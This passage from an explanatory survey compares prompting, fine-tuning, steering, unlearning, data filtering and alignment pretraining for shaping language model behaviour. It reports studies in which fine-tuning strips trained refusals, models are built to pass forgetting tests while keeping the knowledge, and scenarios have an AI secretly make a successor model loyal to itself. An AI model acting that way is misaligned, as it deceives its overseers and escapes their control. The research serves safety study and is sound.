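They also report almost no loss on a knowledge test for a version that sets its own steering strength. It set strengths near zero on that test, so the result is weak evidence of how much actual steering harms performance. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B towards inventiveness, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 25.3% to 29.8%. They didn't measure this side effect for a prompt or a fine-tuned model with the same personality.

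### How the ranking changes with the judge

Human judges can rank the methods differently from a language model. Deng and colleagues asked five people to rank answers to 200 of the study's questions, with 1 as the best. Changing neurons averaged 2.27, the detailed prompt 2.32 and fine-tuning 2.37. Fine-tuning no longer led, as it had on the automatic score, but the differences between these three are too small to establish a new order.

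Jørgensen and Hansen also found AxBench answers that clearly contained the intended topic but got a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, students rated some answers higher than the automatic judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

In most of these studies, putting information or instructions in the context worked better than the alternatives. Prompting did best on AxBench and at finer levels of detail, models made more flexible inferences from facts in the context, and persona prompts predicted individuals better than the available fine-tuned models did. The clearest exceptions involve broad traits. On PersonalityBench, changing neurons gave higher average scores than either prompt in three other models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families.

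Prompting's advantage also depends on the test. These comparisons mostly measure whether a method produces the intended answer when nobody is trying to undermine it. When Maiya and colleagues pressured models to drop a character, trained models stayed in character better than prompted ones.

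## Retraining from scratch compared with adapting an existing model

If neither prompting nor fine-tuning gives the result a developer wants, the remaining option is to pretrain a new model from scratch. Developers rarely do this to change one behaviour, because it costs much more than prompting or fine-tuning. But some changes are reliable only if the model learns from different text during pretraining.

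Fine-tuning can add to a model's training text, but it can't remove documents the model has already learned from. It starts from the representations that pretraining produced, including the overlaps between them that cause a change trained on one prompt to affect responses to others. If Marks and colleagues are right, it also selects among characters that the network can already simulate. A developer who retrains from scratch can choose a new corpus, from which the network learns new representations and a new range of characters.

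Continued pretraining lies between retraining from scratch and adapting an existing model. The model keeps predicting the next token of ordinary documents, as in pretraining, but starts from its existing weights. This can teach it a great deal of new material.

### The cost of each option

A common approximation for the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

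Here an operation is one addition or multiplication. Computing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and computing the gradients takes about four more. The table applies the formula to a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Continued pretraining | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Pretraining from scratch | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |

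Pretraining takes 200,000 times as many operations as fine-tuning in this example. If the fine-tuning run took ten minutes, pretraining at the same speed would take almost four years.

A prompt needs no training, but it adds computation to every request. For the same model, processing a system prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations each time, so after 30,000 requests it has used as much computation as the fine-tuning run. Software can store and reuse part of this work when the prompt stays the same, which reduces the computation considerably.

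The formula leaves out failed runs and data collection. It also underestimates the compute needed for reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate responses before it can be trained on them.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips. They also tried continued pretraining on 1 billion tokens, which would take about 36 hours of computing time at the same speed.

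### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Fine-tuning can require so little training only if most of what the model needs is already in its weights. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users. They found that 1,000 examples were enough to train a pretrained model to follow instructions well.

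Other researchers argued that an existing model can be adapted without retraining from scratch because fine-tuning needs to change few weights. LoRA, for instance, can adapt a model by training less than 1% as many weights as the model contains. Others cited prompts that make a base model follow instructions.

Critics objected that the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took it to mean that a model's performance should stop improving after a little fine-tuning, and found that on many tasks it kept improving. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could use it after just its output layer was retrained. By this definition, the knowledge needed to solve school mathematics problems was not superficial. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities is partly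 the same disagreement about definitions.

### Measuring adaptation by the length of a program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these undefined terms with a quantity. Suppose a friend already has a copy of a pretrained model, and we want to send them a file that makes it solve 70% of a set of mathematics problems. The measure is the size of the smallest file that would work:

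C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the weights θ

Without the model, the file would have to contain everything needed to read English and do arithmetic. The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

No one can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. The researchers built programs that contained either a prompt, training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them, or the weights of a trained adapter. They compressed the prompts and examples with the model, so text that the model predicted well took up little space. Standard software libraries didn't count towards the length.

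The experiments used SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters). The tasks were GSM8K mathematics problems, English-to-French translation, and the IFEval test of instruction following.

Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A 545-byte (4,358-bit) program raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. For translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

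A 151-kilobyte program, about 277 times as long as the 545-byte one, brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on the mathematics problems. This was a gain of only another six percentage points, and still longer programs brought no substantial improvement. The critics' finding that performance keeps improving with more training is compatible with the hypothesis, because most of the gain can require very little information even if the last few points require a great deal.

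Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The best program they found for a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems. The best for the pretrained version solved 67.6%, but it was about 625 kilobytes long. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes gave almost no improvement, because the model was already close to its best. They conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

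Before post-training, SmolLM3's mathematics score kept rising until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. The model takes up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so the program probably contained a complete fine-tuned copy of it. The mathematics dataset takes up only about 4 megabytes, so a program that held the data and repeated the training could in principle be much shorter. The 6.2-gigabyte figure may therefore depend more on how the programs were searched for than on the task.

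The comparison with post-trained models has another weakness on mathematics and IFEval. Those models' post-training included the training data for both tests, so their weights already contained information that a program would otherwise have to supply.

A short program can also have large effects, so a change that is "superficial" in the sense of taking little information can still alter behaviour a lot. Fine-tuning on 36 questionnaire statements was enough to change the moral choices of the models that Lulla and colleagues tested. This measure of superficiality also ignores how much work it took to find the program.

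### Undoing fine-tuning

A change that takes little information to make may also take little to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull:

size of dataset × change in KL divergence from it ≈ the same for every dataset

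If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning dataset, a little further training should move the model 1,000 times as far from the fine-tuning data as from the pretraining data. But the proof assumes that the model learned both datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, and catastrophic forgetting shows that the most recent training often has a large influence.

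In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on three parts of a dataset in turn and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, training was easier when a later copy learned from an earlier one. With Llama-2-7B and the Alpaca dataset, for example, the training error was 0.159 when the second copy was trained on the first copy's answers and 0.202 when the first was trained on the second's. However, the second copy was produced by training the first one further, and this alone may explain why it learned the first copy's answers more easily.

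Another experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but after the negative reviews their positivity scores fell faster and ended lower. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

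This is better evidence that fine-tuning can be fragile, because starting higher wouldn't by itself be expected to make a model end up lower. The researchers deliberately trained the models in the opposite direction, and a model's weights stay the same unless someone changes them, so the result doesn't show that models revert on their own.

Further fine-tuning can also undo a model's trained refusals, sometimes even when the new training data are harmless. A developer who releases the weights can't prevent others from doing this.

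### Whether a model can unlearn facts

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge, such as private details or copyrighted text, without retraining the model from scratch. The ideal result is the model the developer would have had if the material had never been in the training data. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no existing method reliably achieves this. Most instead make the model less likely to produce the knowledge in response to ordinary prompts.

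Testing a method against this ideal requires training a second model without the material, which developers of large models usually can't afford to do. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made the comparison with nine small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They taught each model two sets of invented facts through continued pretraining, then tried to remove one set. They compared the results with models given the same training without that set.

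A common test compares the unlearned model with a model that never learned the facts, using the same phrasings that the unlearning method trained on. Many unlearned models passed, but on new phrasings they still gave the supposedly forgotten answers a much higher probability than the comparison model did. The average difference in loss was 2.82, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. Among the models produced by methods that train on the model's answers, 77% to 87% still held some of the knowledge. Methods that edit the weights more directly made models forget the facts on new phrasings too, but damaged their knowledge of facts they were supposed to keep.

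Yang and Yeung also built models to pass tests of forgetting while keeping the knowledge in their weights. They subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers that were supposed to be forgotten, which made those answers about 22,000 times less likely relative to the rest. In 12 of 45 cases, the models passed every test based only on outputs. A developer therefore can't show that knowledge is gone just by showing that the model no longer produces it.

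The way a question uses the forgotten fact matters too. A model might no longer be able to name an actor's nationality, for example, but still know which continent his country is in. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six methods on three models with direct questions and six kinds of indirect question. They measured forgetting as

1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning

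A score of 100% means the model can't answer any of the questions, 0% means nothing has changed, and a negative score means it has improved. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Unlearning method | Direct question | Chain of two facts | Ruling out alternatives | Reasoning back from a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to make the answers less likely (gradient ascent) | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
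| Treating the answers as rejected responses (NPO) | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Subtracting the weight changes that taught the facts (task vector) | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| Disrupting the activations (RMU) | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |
| Shifting attention away from key words | 5.8% | −16.3% | 71.0% | −43.9% |

For the first three methods, a test with only direct questions would miss much of the remaining knowledge. For the last two, a high forgetting score on indirect questions can mean damaged reasoning rather than lost knowledge. After attention shifting, the model could still answer nearly all the direct questions it had answered before, but it failed most of those that required ruling out alternatives. It clearly still had the facts, so the method had probably damaged its ability to use them in that kind of question.

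Further training is a harder test of unlearning than asking new questions. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) used further training to recover at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining, for every unlearning method it tried that had left the model's other abilities in good condition. Training on other subjects can also restore forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless sentences with the same grammatical form as the forgotten material brought back more of it than training on sentences about the same topic.

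Some researchers report more durable unlearning methods. In an example from *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), a model still didn't give an unlearned birth date after further training, while models treated with three other methods did. One question isn't enough to tell how often the method works, and a method that withstands one kind of further training may not withstand another.

### Unlearning a persona

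Unlearning usually targets facts, but developers might also want to remove a persona. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models unable to act out five personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil), even when instructed to in a system prompt. They tested six post-trained models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The goal is to stop a model from answering in these personas, not to erase its knowledge of them, so a model could pass and still be able to describe them.

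Methods designed for facts often failed at this. After one of them was applied, Llama-3.1-8B was much less likely to repeat its earlier rude answers word for word, but its new answers were almost as rude. Two other methods seemed to remove most of the rudeness, but the judge could make sense of only 19 of 250 answers from one method and 3 from the other.

The researchers' own method, PACE, starts with a persona vector that contrasts the unwanted persona with a desirable counterpart, such as a polite one. Training then changes the weights so that a prompt for the unwanted persona no longer moves the activations far along this vector. For each question, the penalty is

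max( 0, s_t − s_c + m )

Here s_t is the position along the vector after a prompt for the unwanted persona, s_c is the original model's position after a prompt for the counterpart, and m is a safety margin. If s_c is 2 and m is 1, an s_t of 5 gets a penalty of 4, and an s_t of 1 or below gets none. A second penalty keeps the rest of the activations pointing in the same direction as the counterpart's, so the model can still answer sensibly.

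The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on scales from 0 to 100. Suppression is 100 when the judge detects no trace of the persona.

| Persona | Suppression | Quality of answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 → 100.0 | 70.2 → 93.0 | 68.7 → 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 → 93.6 | 65.0 → 56.5 | 68.7 → 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 → 100.0 | 74.1 → 93.2 | 68.7 → 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 → 100.0 | 73.5 → 91.9 | 68.7 → 64.3 |

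PACE removed nearly all visible traces of these personas but lowered general ability by three to five points. It wasn't always much better than older methods. For example, NPO scored 99.5 for suppressing sycophancy in the same model and lowered general ability by less than one point, though it had almost no effect on hallucination. A single language model both selected PACE's training examples and scored the results, so PACE may partly have learned to avoid what that model detects.

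When another language model made five attempts per question to bring the persona back, suppression of sycophancy in Llama fell from 99.5 to 75.5, and suppression of hallucination fell from 90.5 to 70.5. Impoliteness stayed fully suppressed, and it also stayed suppressed when the researchers translated the prompts into four other languages. These tests vary only the text the model receives, so they can't show whether the persona would return after further fine-tuning. This matters because the method is meant for open-weight models, which anyone can train.

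### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

A model can't recover a fact it never learned, so filtering the pretraining data might give more lasting protection than unlearning or refusal training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

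The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which were about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version removed all of these. Another version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep the harmless ones, which roughly halved the share removed in that phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

The team measured the remaining knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions, as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. Many of these are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

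A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's activations when it processes harmful text, at first did about as well as filtering. But ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid its effect, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

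They also point out that 300 million tokens is not much, about 0.05% of the text used in pretraining. Someone able to run a short fine-tuning job could probably run a longer one. They expect finding good training material to be harder, since the text that would teach the subject is specialised and expensive to put together.

Filtering facts out of the training data can't stop a model from using them when they appear in its context. When the team put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about it. An assistant that searches the web could find the missing facts the same way. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but all the defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models further and supplied the text. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from this weakness by giving the model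 access to a database of sensitive facts only when it is serving trusted users.

Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies than for facts. When other teams filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a technical fact only from the few documents that contain it, but can become rude or obliging without any precise information. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

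Adding false information didn't help either. The researchers rewrote biology texts to contain errors and mixed them into the last phase of pretraining, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn, but the filtered models often scored higher afterwards. They suspect the texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining data to influence how a model tends to behave, rather than to remove knowledge. Pretraining text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Like the invented documents about reward hacking, these could make a model behave worse.

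The team wrote 4,174 scenarios in which an AI chooses between an acceptable action and a tempting but misaligned one, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to itself. For 2,671 of them, language models wrote thousands of articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and either set made up about 1% of the training text. The remaining 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents.

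The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action when the prompt described them as an AI assistant.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The 9% figure alone would be weak evidence, because the model had read an average of about 2,800 documents about each of those scenarios. The 6% figure is more convincing, because the model had read no documents written specifically about those scenarios. Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The documents about bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none on the other scenarios.

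All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Given a system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on bad examples also did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

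A developer with an existing base model could get most of the benefit of good examples without pretraining from scratch, at a small fraction of the cost. A model given good examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training. A model given them in continued pretraining instead, with 500 million tokens of good examples and 500 million of earlier text, did so 15.2% of the time. Continued pretraining can't remove hazardous knowledge in the same way, because later training can add documents but can't undo the effect of earlier ones.

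Adding the good examples lowered average performance on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. Some individual losses were larger. For example, the model that saw good examples throughout pretraining fell from 85% to 74% on a set of easy science questions. Because pretraining was expensive, the team trained only one model of each kind and couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance.

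The scenarios also ask for a single choice between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools. The post-training was simple by the standards of large AI companies and didn't include reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. O'Brien and colleagues had trained the ordinary model, so the main evidence on both kinds of change to pretraining data comes from models of the same size and design.

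Good examples in pretraining also failed to prevent emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on narrowly harmful data.
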